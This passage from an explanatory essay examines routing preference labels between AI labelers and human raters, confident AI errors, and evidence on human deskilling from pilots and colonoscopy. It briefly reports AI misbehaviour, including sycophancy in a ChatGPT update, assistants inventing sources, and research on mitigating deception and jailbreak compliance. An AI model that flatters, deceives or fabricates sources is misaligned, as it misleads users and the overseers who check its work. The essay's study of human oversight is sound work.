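In HyPER, sending a pair to a person helped most when the prompt was moderately complex or moderately sensitive. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person, while very complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the AI. A router that sends people the hardest cases may therefore waste some of their time.

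### Google DeepMind's fact-checkers

The best evidence for routing comes from a study with human raters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated the majority verdict as the correct answer.

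The AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict, so a split of 62% to 38% counted as a confidence of 0.62.

In the first wave, 475 people from the crowdwork site Prolific rated the sentences without AI help. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%, both well below the AI's 87.7%. (An appendix gives the majority vote as 84.7%, still below the AI.) But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, people did better than the AI. Letting people decide those 280 and the AI decide the rest gave a better result than either alone.

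| Who decides | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Raters without help (majority vote) | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with unaided raters on the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with raters on the 280 who also saw the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

The gain of 1.6 points from unaided raters is statistically significant but probably a slight overestimate. Raters had judged all the sentences, and the researchers calculated afterward what routing would have achieved. They chose the 0.62 threshold because it was among the best for these same sentences, and they had no separate set to test it on. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also an old model now, and crowdworkers might outperform a stronger AI rater on fewer sentences.

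### Help that misled the raters

The 91.3% in the last row came from raters who saw quotations the AI had found. Jain and colleagues chose this kind of help after a second wave of ten experiments, each with a separate group of about 72 raters. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. This was a hard test because the AI was less accurate on the low-confidence sentences than the people it was helping.

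| What raters saw | Effect when the AI's verdict was right | Effect when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better (79% against 71% without help) | No clear change (64% against 62%) |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
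| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict with something that made it more convincing, either a confidence score or the AI's evidence and reasoning. These raters did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Warnings that the verdict might be incorrect didn't prevent the over-reliance.

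Quoted evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3% for individual raters. This is plausibly because the AI can find the right page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, while raters who see only the page have to reach their own conclusion.

The team also offered some raters double their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. Among raters working without help, those offered the bonus did better on the sentences the AI had misjudged (67.1% against 61.4%), but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. Among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, the bonus did not reduce over-reliance on the AI.

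### When the raters improved

In a third wave, raters from the same pool rated the full set of 1,918 sentences again. Individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7%. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, it rose from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1%. Jain and colleagues attribute these gains to the raters' practice on this task and on similar tasks for other teams.

After that, showing raters the AI's quoted evidence no longer brought a significant gain, and showing them its full output, with verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing itself still worked, giving 90.3% accuracy with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw evidence.

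Those last two numbers make the earlier 91.3% look less impressive. The 89.3% for unaided raters came from the first wave. The round that tested evidence came later, and people who had taken part in earlier experiments could join it. The researchers acknowledge that practice may explain part of the difference. When both groups worked in the same period, the difference was 0.2 points.

This wave is also relevant to Bainbridge's argument, because it suggests that raters' judgment improves with use. The evidence is imperfect, since the study compared averages for a changing group and weaker raters may have dropped out. It also shows skill being gained, while Bainbridge was concerned with skill being lost. Still, the 7.6-point rise is larger than the gain from routing or from any form of AI help in the study. A company that routes most cases away from people should want to know how much of such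 a rise it is giving up.

### The errors nobody was asked about

The paper's percentages also show where the AI made its mistakes. The counts below are calculated from the figures Jain and colleagues published, so rounding may put them off by one or two.

The AI got 12.3% of 1,918 sentences wrong, or about 236. On the 280 low-confidence sentences it got 39.5% wrong, or about 111. The other 125 errors were therefore among the 1,638 sentences that routing never sends to a person.

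| | AI alone | Routing to unaided raters | Routing to raters with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 280 low-confidence sentences | 111 | 80 | 43 |
| Errors in the 1,638 confident sentences | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Total | 236 | 205 | 168 |

Sending people only the low-confidence sentences used their time efficiently, because those sentences were about five times as likely to contain an AI error as confident ones (39.5% against 7.6%). But more than half of the errors were in the confident sentences, which people did not review. As raters corrected more of the low-confidence sentences, confident errors made up a larger share of the errors that remained, rising from 61% with unaided raters to 74% with raters who had evidence. Even if raters had judged all 280 low-confidence sentences perfectly, the combined accuracy of the AI and raters would have been only 93.5%.

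The confident mistakes that routing leaves in the data may also do more harm in training than errors on close calls, which may partly cancel out. When a labeler consistently assigns high confidence to something false, the assistant learns it.

Having people also decide the sentences the AI was confident about would have made things worse. By the same arithmetic, the raters' majority vote is right on about 82% of those sentences, compared with 92% for the AI. The 125 errors would have become about 290, or still over 200 using the appendix's higher figure for the raters. On most sentences, an ordinary rater who overrules the AI is more likely to be wrong than right. This is the study's best argument for routing, and it doesn't depend on human labor being expensive.

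### Moving the threshold

A defender of routing can reply that the threshold doesn't have to be 0.62. A developer who worries about confident mistakes can raise it and send people more cases. But in the DeepMind data, once the threshold passed about 0.74, the combination no longer beat the AI alone, because people were taking over sentences that the AI judged better than they did. More skilled raters might justify a higher threshold, but even in the third wave the best threshold was never above 0.75.

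*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes an earlier method, COIN, that uses a statistical bound to set the threshold so that the error rate among accepted answers stays below a chosen limit. A developer could set that limit at 2% bad labels, and the threshold would then determine how many cases people must handle. If the labeler's confidence is a poor guide to its errors, though, meeting the limit could mean sending people nearly everything.

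Whether this routing works depends heavily on how the system measures confidence. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, gave a recent OpenAI model descriptions of 500 weighted three-sided dice and asked it to predict 100 rolls and state its confidence from 0 to 100. When the description contained no information, the model's average confidence was 91. When the description gave the weighting away almost completely, its predictions were nearly perfect and its average confidence was 15. A router that relied on stated confidence would have accepted the blind guesses and sent the nearly perfect predictions to people. DeepMind's measure, agreement across repeated runs, tracked accuracy fairly well, so Lail's result is an argument against relying on a model's stated confidence, not against routing in general.

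Lail also points out that a judge can be uncertain because it lacks information about what people would prefer, or because people disagree, in which case another label helps little. A router that doesn't separate the two will keep sending reviewers examples such as pairs of equally good poems. On 3,113 language questions, each with answers from 100 people, Lail sent the top tenth for more human labels. Choosing them by the judge's estimated uncertainty from missing information removed 83% more error than choosing by its total uncertainty. Picking the questions with the fewest labels so far did about as well, so a developer may not need the more elaborate method.

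A second AI may not catch the first one's confident mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a panel of three language models reviewed 84 of one AI judge's most confident errors and gave the same wrong answer on 82 of them. For a different judge, it did so on 73 of 84. More AI opinions seem to add little in the cases where the developer needs a different one. That matters for designs such as *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), which sends uncertain cases to a stronger AI model and never to people.

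The other reply is that a developer can add a random sample of confident cases to the reviewers' work. RLTHF already does this on a small scale. Before GPT-4o's easy labels are accepted, people check a few of them, less than 0.1% of the data. For the 161,000 training dialogues, that would be at most about 160 pairs. If people disagree with too many, the developer rewrites the labeler's instructions. A check of this size would expose a labeler that had misunderstood the task. But a bias that made 2% of the labels wrong would produce about three disagreements, which a developer could easily attribute to differences in taste.

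Human labels can also direct checking toward a model's mistakes, including confident ones. In Skywork-Reward-V2, people carefully label a small set of pairs, which the developers use to test their reward model. For each pair the model gets wrong, the system retrieves up to eight similar pairs from an unchecked pool and has language models relabel them, guided by human-labeled examples. For a pair the model judges correctly with 90% confidence, the system retrieves only one. In an experiment on the first round, human checking raised the reward model's average score by 2.3 points, while checking by language models alone raised it by 0.1. But when Liu and colleagues scaled up to tens of millions of pairs, they used no further human labels and kept many pairs simply because the reward model agreed with them.

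### When leftover errors train the model

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested choosing examples by uncertainty. It trained models on mathematics problems, using each model's own most common answer as the label, but replaced the labels of 20% of the problems with the true answers. Choosing the problems the model was most uncertain about worked about as well as choosing at random. On the middle-sized of three models, the average test score was 31.5% with uncertain problems and 32.2% with random ones, compared with 41.1% when all the labels were true. Whether the problems were chosen by uncertainty or at random, the remaining wrong labels reinforced themselves until training collapsed.

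The model's uncertainty does not measure how much harm a wrong label does. Suppose the model answers each of two problems eight times, and a wrong answer beats the right one 5–3 on the first and 7–1 on the second. The training method rescales the rewards within each group of eight, and in both cases the wrong label gives a signal of the same total size as the correct one, in exactly the opposite direction. Choosing by uncertainty corrects the 5–3 problem first, although the wrong label on the 7–1 problem is just as misleading.

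When Wang and colleagues instead used the true answers to pick the most misleading errors, scores on the two larger models rose clearly. Their practical version has to predict which errors those are, and it discards doubtful problems that nobody has checked. It reached 37.1% on the middle-sized model and came within a point of the score with fully correct labels on the largest. The experiment used math problems, which have definite answers, and the models labeled their own work. The collapse may be slower or absent with a separate AI labeler. Still, the experiment weakens the assumption that corrections help most where the AI is unsure.

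### The people behind the human labels

The results for routing also come from people who did not learn the work on hard examples alone. The raters for RLTHF's two datasets labeled every example, as did MultiPref's crowdworkers. In DeepMind's first wave, the AI was confident about roughly six in seven of the sentences. Only some of DeepMind's later rounds were limited to lower-confidence sentences, in sessions of one to three hours. The measured gains therefore apply to a company's first reviewers and may not hold for replacements who learn the work under routing.

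## The case that raters are not like pilots

Bainbridge's warning about losing skills through lack of practice comes from industrial plants and cockpits, and labeling differs from both in ways that could make the danger much smaller. Some of the objections below have named advocates, while others are reconstructed from what Bainbridge and later researchers wrote.

### Labels can wait

A pilot has to fly the plane as soon as the autopilot disconnects, but a reviewer who suspects a batch of labels is wrong can set it aside for a few days. The developer can pause training, have the AI labeler redo the batch under better instructions, and restart from an earlier saved copy of the model.

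No named critic objects that raters are unlike pilots, but most of the objection follows from what Bainbridge wrote about stopping a process. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, she thought it should be automatic. Where operators can leave the process alone for several minutes, they have time to work out what is happening and stop it by hand. A failure that unfolds within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the plant. Her difficult cases are processes that nobody can switch off and someone has to stabilize, such as an aircraft in the air.

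A training run is an easy case by that standard. Operators of an automated process lose, among other things, their up-to-date picture of it, and a reviewer with a free week can rebuild much of that picture by reading.

But being able to stop training with little loss only helps if someone knows there is a reason to stop. Bainbridge noted that sudden breakdowns are relatively easy to identify, and she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". An AI labeler that has picked up a bias does not fail obviously, because its labels still arrive on time and in the right format, and the reward model trains on them as usual. In the twenty-rater company, 188 confident mistakes a week add up to about 1,500 in eight weeks, scattered among some 150,000 labels. If the first sign of trouble is that the finished assistant behaves oddly, the developer can still discard the run. It then has to work out which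 labels caused the problem, and diagnosing faults is one of the skills Bainbridge expected people to lose.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) draws a similar distinction for AI systems that do safety research. Developers will know they have failed if the research finds no way to make the next model safe, but if it contains systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents spot, they will be confident in a model that isn't safe. Label errors are probably easier to catch than research errors, because a developer can try out the assistant before releasing it, but OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy in its 2025 ChatGPT update. Developers can limit how long a mistake does harm by undoing it, but only after someone notices it.

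### How much skill there was to lose

Pilots train for years, whereas the people who labeled answers for the first chatbots were typically crowdworkers, and they often disagreed with one another. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that agreement in early projects was 76% among the raters OpenAI selected to work on GPT-3 and 63% at Anthropic. Two raters choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time.

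A simple model turns these rates into a rough measure of skill. Suppose each pair has one right answer, and each rater finds it with probability q, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 76% then means that each rater is right about 86% of the time, and 63% means about 75%. Both rates are second-hand and years out of date, and OpenAI had screened its raters for agreeing with each other, so the rates don't show that one company's raters were better than the other's. They do suggest an objection, again a reconstruction, that if raters were only this skilled, automation has little skill to destroy. The training worked anyway, because a reward model learns from tens of thousands of labels and the raters' random mistakes mostly cancel out.

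But low agreement is weak evidence of low skill. Lodoen and Orchard point out that a question can have several good answers, and unclear instructions also lower the quality of labels. They mention one team that relied on a "super group" of raters who agreed closely with experts, which suggests that some raters were better than others. The raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study improved, apparently with practice.

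Low skill among raters would not be reassuring, because errors can average out over many labels but not when a reviewer checks a single one. If a reviewer is right 86% of the time, an AI labeler is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 18% of pairs, and the reviewer will be right in only about a quarter of those disagreements. Such a reviewer can produce useful training data but can't correct a good AI labeler without help. If the early raters had little skill to lose, a company that wants its labeler checked needs reviewers who are more skilled than those raters.

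### Skill brought from another profession

One way to get raters whose expertise doesn't come from labeling is to hire specialists, as xAI planned to do when it cut its generalist tutors. An accountant who reviews an AI system's answer about depreciation learned the subject by keeping books, and would know just as much about it if an AI labeler took over 94% of the comparisons. This objection has no named advocate either, but it is hard to dismiss because specialists could do less labeling without losing their expertise.

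Calling in accountants as experts works only as long as they keep doing accounting, because experts need practice too. Bainbridge considered a plant where the operator only watches and calls a supervisor when something looks wrong. She pointed out that the supervisor can't take over either without reviewing the relevant knowledge and practicing the crucial skills.

An accountant who quits to label data full-time no longer keeps books. One who stays at the firm may find that AI does more of the bookkeeping each year, and start-ups already pay professionals to help make that happen. Today's senior accountants would still recognize a suspicious ledger, but new ones might never learn to. An AI company would then depend on reviewers trained at other firms, and it has no control over that training.

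Professional knowledge also covers only part of the job. The accountant can tell whether the depreciation is right, but may not know that the assistant tends to invent sources, or that its answers have become longer since last month. People learn those things by reading a lot of its output.

### Moving people up a level

Perhaps people don't need to judge individual answers at all. They could write the principles and rubrics, decide which tests a model must pass, and examine the finished product. frmsaul (2026) makes a version of this argument about safety research in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong. frmsaul wants AI systems to take over the research tasks that produce a number anyone can check. People would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, and they would have more time to work out what could go wrong, design new measures and interpret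 surprising results.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried much of this arrangement on ten known failures of language models, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, got the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks, and tried again.

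The score for each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that the training closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark, 60% on another and none on a third, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving on two benchmarks and ignoring the third. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

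For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest favored the agents. The people submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so its score probably includes some luck. The researchers read the result as support for dividing the work so that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

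In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model with Anthropic's full alignment training. The winning data had about 2,400 examples. Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, an older model, but it needed them to train far more than the avoidance of ten failures.

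These results make it plausible that people can stop judging individual answers when a failure already has a good test. But someone has to discover the failure first. Chen and colleagues list this as a weakness of their approach, because a new or rare problem has no benchmark for the agents to improve on. People who read ordinary answers all day are one source of such discoveries, which a company loses if it moves them all to writing principles.

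No operating procedure can cover every possibility, so designers expect operators to fill the gaps. Bainbridge also found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. A list of principles for an AI labeler has gaps too, and the people who write it need some way to find them.

Testing the finished model is one way to catch faults, and it works for obvious ones. Anyone who asked Anthropic's early assistant a few controversial questions would have noticed that it was evasive. A slight preference for longer answers is harder to notice unless someone already suspects it.

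### When the AI judges better than people do

The most radical objection is that human skill will stop mattering because AI judges will be good enough without it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) partly support this in Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI at the human level, and they expect supervision to get harder as a system pulls further ahead of its supervisor. For sufficiently powerful systems, their plan therefore "does not rely purely on human overseers" and also uses AI for oversight. People still have a part in that plan, so the claim that their skill won't matter at all is a reconstruction that goes further than the plan does.

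For some ordinary labeling, the objection may already be close to true. In 2023, assistants trained on Google's AI labels did about as well as those trained on human labels, and models have improved a lot since. The objection faces a harder test in work that has no benchmark, where expert opinion is the only standard.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built such a test from AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four experienced researchers independently scored each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test kept only judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about after the discussion, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. To estimate how well people would do on it, the team checked the answers against scores from researchers in the other discussion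 pair.

| Who is compared with the researchers' judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Other researchers, before discussion | 53% |
| Other researchers, after discussion, strong confidence only | 68% |
| Other researchers, on the final 92 pairs | 77% |
| Best AI model (Claude Fable 5), on the final 92 pairs | 60% |

With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so Fable 5's 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Chance could also explain almost every other model's score. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on those tests apparently doesn't guarantee good judgment of research proposals.

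The human lead of 77 to 60 is less impressive than it looks, however, because the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models had not, and because the test left out the pairs on which people were unsure. Before any discussion, experienced safety researchers agreed with one another barely more often than chance. Low agreement among crowdworkers is therefore also weaker evidence that they lack skill than it seemed earlier.

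Chen and colleagues' agents did well where they could use a score to check whether a method had worked. TASTE has no such score, and models struggled to predict the researchers' preferences. Preference labeling for code or arithmetic resembles the agents' work, while labeling a delicate refusal or a long report is closer to TASTE, though this may change. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, and Fable 5 already agreed with the researchers on 69% of 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions.

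Even a much higher score on TASTE would not settle whether developers can do without skilled people. Its answer key records which proposal the researchers preferred, not which one led to better research. A model could get a low score because it has poor judgment or because it noticed something the researchers missed. Baig and colleagues had to use human judgment as the standard because the work is hard to verify. If the researchers who provide those judgments fall out of practice, a model could score higher by agreeing with worse judgments.

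## Whether judgment fades when routine work is automated: pilots, doctors and programmers

Supporters and critics of Bainbridge's argument first disagree over whether raters' judgment weakens once an AI labeler takes away most of their practice. No one has tracked raters' skills through such a change, so the nearest evidence comes from airline pilots, doctors who search the bowel for growths, and programmers learning on the job.

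### Sixteen pilots without the flight computer

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away the automation piece by piece. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. All of them had learned to fly from basic instruments early in their careers, but only two still practiced it even occasionally, and none still practiced navigating by radio beacon.

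To test hand-eye skills, the researchers had pilots follow a programmed route in three ways: on autopilot, by hand while a display told them which way to steer, and by hand from basic instruments alone. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or went far off course. On arrival, pilots missed 8% of their assigned speeds with the autopilot, 23% by hand with the steering display, and 15% from basic instruments. None of these differences was statistically significant. The skills held up less well in the busiest phase, when a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. There, speed errors rose from 6% with the steering display to 38% without it. (These figures come from the paper's table. One sentence in its text has the two conditions the other way round.)

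Next, the researchers switched off the flight computer, which normally tracks the plane's position and moves on to each new leg of the route. All but one of the 16 pilots could still tune a beacon, and the same number could fly to it. But only one got through the arrival, the approach and the climb away without a significant error. Seven misjudged by two miles or more the point where they had to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read off the chart and said aloud.

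The pilots Casner and colleagues studied remembered how to work the radios. The researchers attribute the serious errors to pilots who did not keep checking the chart, working out their position and deciding what had to happen next.

The study has no scores from earlier in these pilots' careers and no comparison group that had kept navigating by beacon. It therefore shows that experienced pilots navigated badly without the computer, but their decline can only be inferred. An older experiment, which Casner and colleagues describe, measured decline directly. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills had barely suffered, but they were significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing the plane's position and recognizing abnormal situations. However, four months without any flying is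 a more severe break from practice than four months of watching a computer fly.

### Instruments that were wrong

The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots about them.

| Fault | Pilot remarked on it | Pilot cross-checked other instruments | Pilot diagnosed it | Effect on the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
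| Heading indicator skewed | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many responded poorly. Five pilots never looked at the other altimeters, which were working, and all five left their assigned altitude. Seven of the eleven who looked also left theirs. When the airspeed readings were wrong, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

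Seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings. They did no better than the other nine on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots in such training may rehearse a few familiar failures without learning to handle unfamiliar ones. But with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

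An experimenter asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the flight computer on, and 5% of the time when they had to navigate themselves. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (r = .56). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots lose their skills when they "set it and forget it," but not when they follow what the computer is doing.

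That reading is plausible, but with only 16 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Something else, such as fatigue, might also make a pilot both daydream and navigate badly. If the reading is right, it is partly good news for human supervision, because watching a machine closely would count as practice. But reviewers have little to watch, because routing keeps them from seeing most of the labeler's work.

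### Which half of flying resembles rating

Casner's reassuring results concern handling the controls, so they have little bearing on raters. The results on the thinking that flying requires are more relevant. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot has to build a mental picture of the flight, rely on it and keep updating it, and called this "flat-out intellectual work". Someone judging a long answer also has to keep the question's requirements in mind, notice a claim that doesn't fit, and look outside the answer to check it. A reviewer who finds a citation odd but approves the label without opening the source makes the same mistake as the pilots who remarked on the altimeter but never looked at another one.

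The pilots' work is still only loosely comparable to reviewing. Many of their navigation errors were failures to do the next thing in time, and reviewers are rarely pressed for time, so the instrument faults are more relevant. But the pilots had a second altimeter that showed the plane's true altitude, and a reviewer has no similar way to check which of two refusals is kinder.

### Finer measurements of flying by hand

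Other researchers have found more damage to hand-eye skills than Casner's team did. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and leave most of the flying to automation, held the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic maneuvers without automation. The pilots rated their own skills highly, but their flying fell below the US certification standard for airline pilots on all five maneuvers.

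These results conflict less than they seem to. Casner's team counted only deviations large enough to matter in operation, while a continuous measure of accuracy or a certification standard also picks up smaller ones. The team did mention some atrophy, comparing it to the "rustiness" that Ebbatson and colleagues reported in a 2010 study that related airline pilots' handling to their recent flying. A company that tests its reviewers only on glaring errors could miss a gradual decline in the same way. Asking reviewers about their own skills would also be unreliable if they judge them as poorly as those 30 pilots did.

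*Flying the Needles* compares pilots in different jobs, so it doesn't establish how much of the gap between them comes from automation and how much from making fewer landings. The distinction hardly matters for raters, because an AI labeler would reduce both the number of judgments they make and the share they make alone.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 flying overnight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and two copilots had to fly by hand at high altitude while the captain was resting. One of them kept pulling the nose up. The plane climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people aboard died. The airspeed readings had recovered within about a minute, and a stall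 warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never diagnosed the stall, according to the 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA.

This is close to the situation Bainbridge described, in which a machine hands over control without warning to people who have mostly been monitoring it. It shows that such a handover can be fatal even with a working aircraft and qualified pilots, but one accident can't show how often that happens. Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their airspeed readings in much the same way and landed safely, and investigators study a crash because it went badly.

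We also cannot isolate the cause from a single accident. The BEA found that the copilots had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude, so they may never have learned the skill rather than lost it. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the plane became so slow that its computers rejected the sensor readings, then came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which made the correct action seem dangerous. Casner's simulator test is better evidence that experienced pilots in general find this kind of failure hard, since 15 of 16 pilots set off the stall warning when their airspeed readings were wrong. And because labeling doesn't require an immediate response, the accident supports Bainbridge's point about sudden takeover more than it supports any prediction about labeling.

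### Doctors who found fewer growths

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors measure one another by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom they find at least one. AI systems now also analyze the video and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI after they had begun using it to detect polyps. Four Polish centers had introduced the AI in late 2021 and then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of six percentage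 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience. This makes the result striking, but it also makes a loss of skill in only three months a little hard to believe.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, sets out the main objections. The study was observational, so the later patients may have had fewer growths. The paper doesn't make clear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random. It doesn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find, and it had too few procedures to follow individual doctors. However, the share of women fell from 62% to 55%, which should have raised the detection rate because men are more likely to have adenomas.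 The rate fell instead, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The other results are milder than the headline figure. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop was not statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, and doctors found eight cancers after AI was introduced, compared with six before.

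van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that shares its title with the study, offer an explanation that would fit this pattern. They call it "skill reallocation". If the AI reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They think this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. The study did not measure where doctors directed their attention, so it can't confirm the idea. In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as meant to generate hypotheses and called for trials to find out whether the effect is genuine.

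It is also possible that the doctors kept their skill but searched less carefully. Zhou points to an earlier eye-tracking study in which viewers' eyes moved less far across the screen when the AI was on. In an interview for UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, Shazia Siddique described the Polish result as vigilance that can slip once the AI is off. A habit of waiting for the AI's box to appear could form within three months and fade just as quickly.

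### Two studies that found no loss

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese hospital for three years. The hospital had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so the same doctors worked with and without it throughout. The researchers matched 2,356 patients from each kind of room and tracked each group's cumulative detection performance. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of 25% or more kept improving, and the others neither improved nor declined.

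Three years is a much better test of lasting skill loss than three months. But other things change in three years, including the doctors' experience, and their ordinary improvement could hide a loss caused by AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise approving editorial, notes that the study covered a single hospital, left out beginners, and had developers of the AI system on its team.

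Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that doctors in the same data found more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suspect that the AI's boxes draw attention away from serious growths and toward trivial ones. *Reply to Henry and East*, by Okumura's team, gives the counts as 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. It argues that numbers this small more likely reflect differences between the patients, since a two-centimeter tumor is hard to overlook with or without AI. The reply's percentages, 1.8% and 0.7%, imply a wider gap than its counts do. The exchange concerns how doctors perform while using AI, so it doesn't undermine the finding that their unaided detection held steady. It does raise doubt about detection rates as a measure, since they count a patient with one tiny growth the same as a patient with a large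 one. A reviewer's agreement rate has the same flaw if it treats a clumsy phrase and a dangerous instruction as equal errors.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least five millimeters.

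| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

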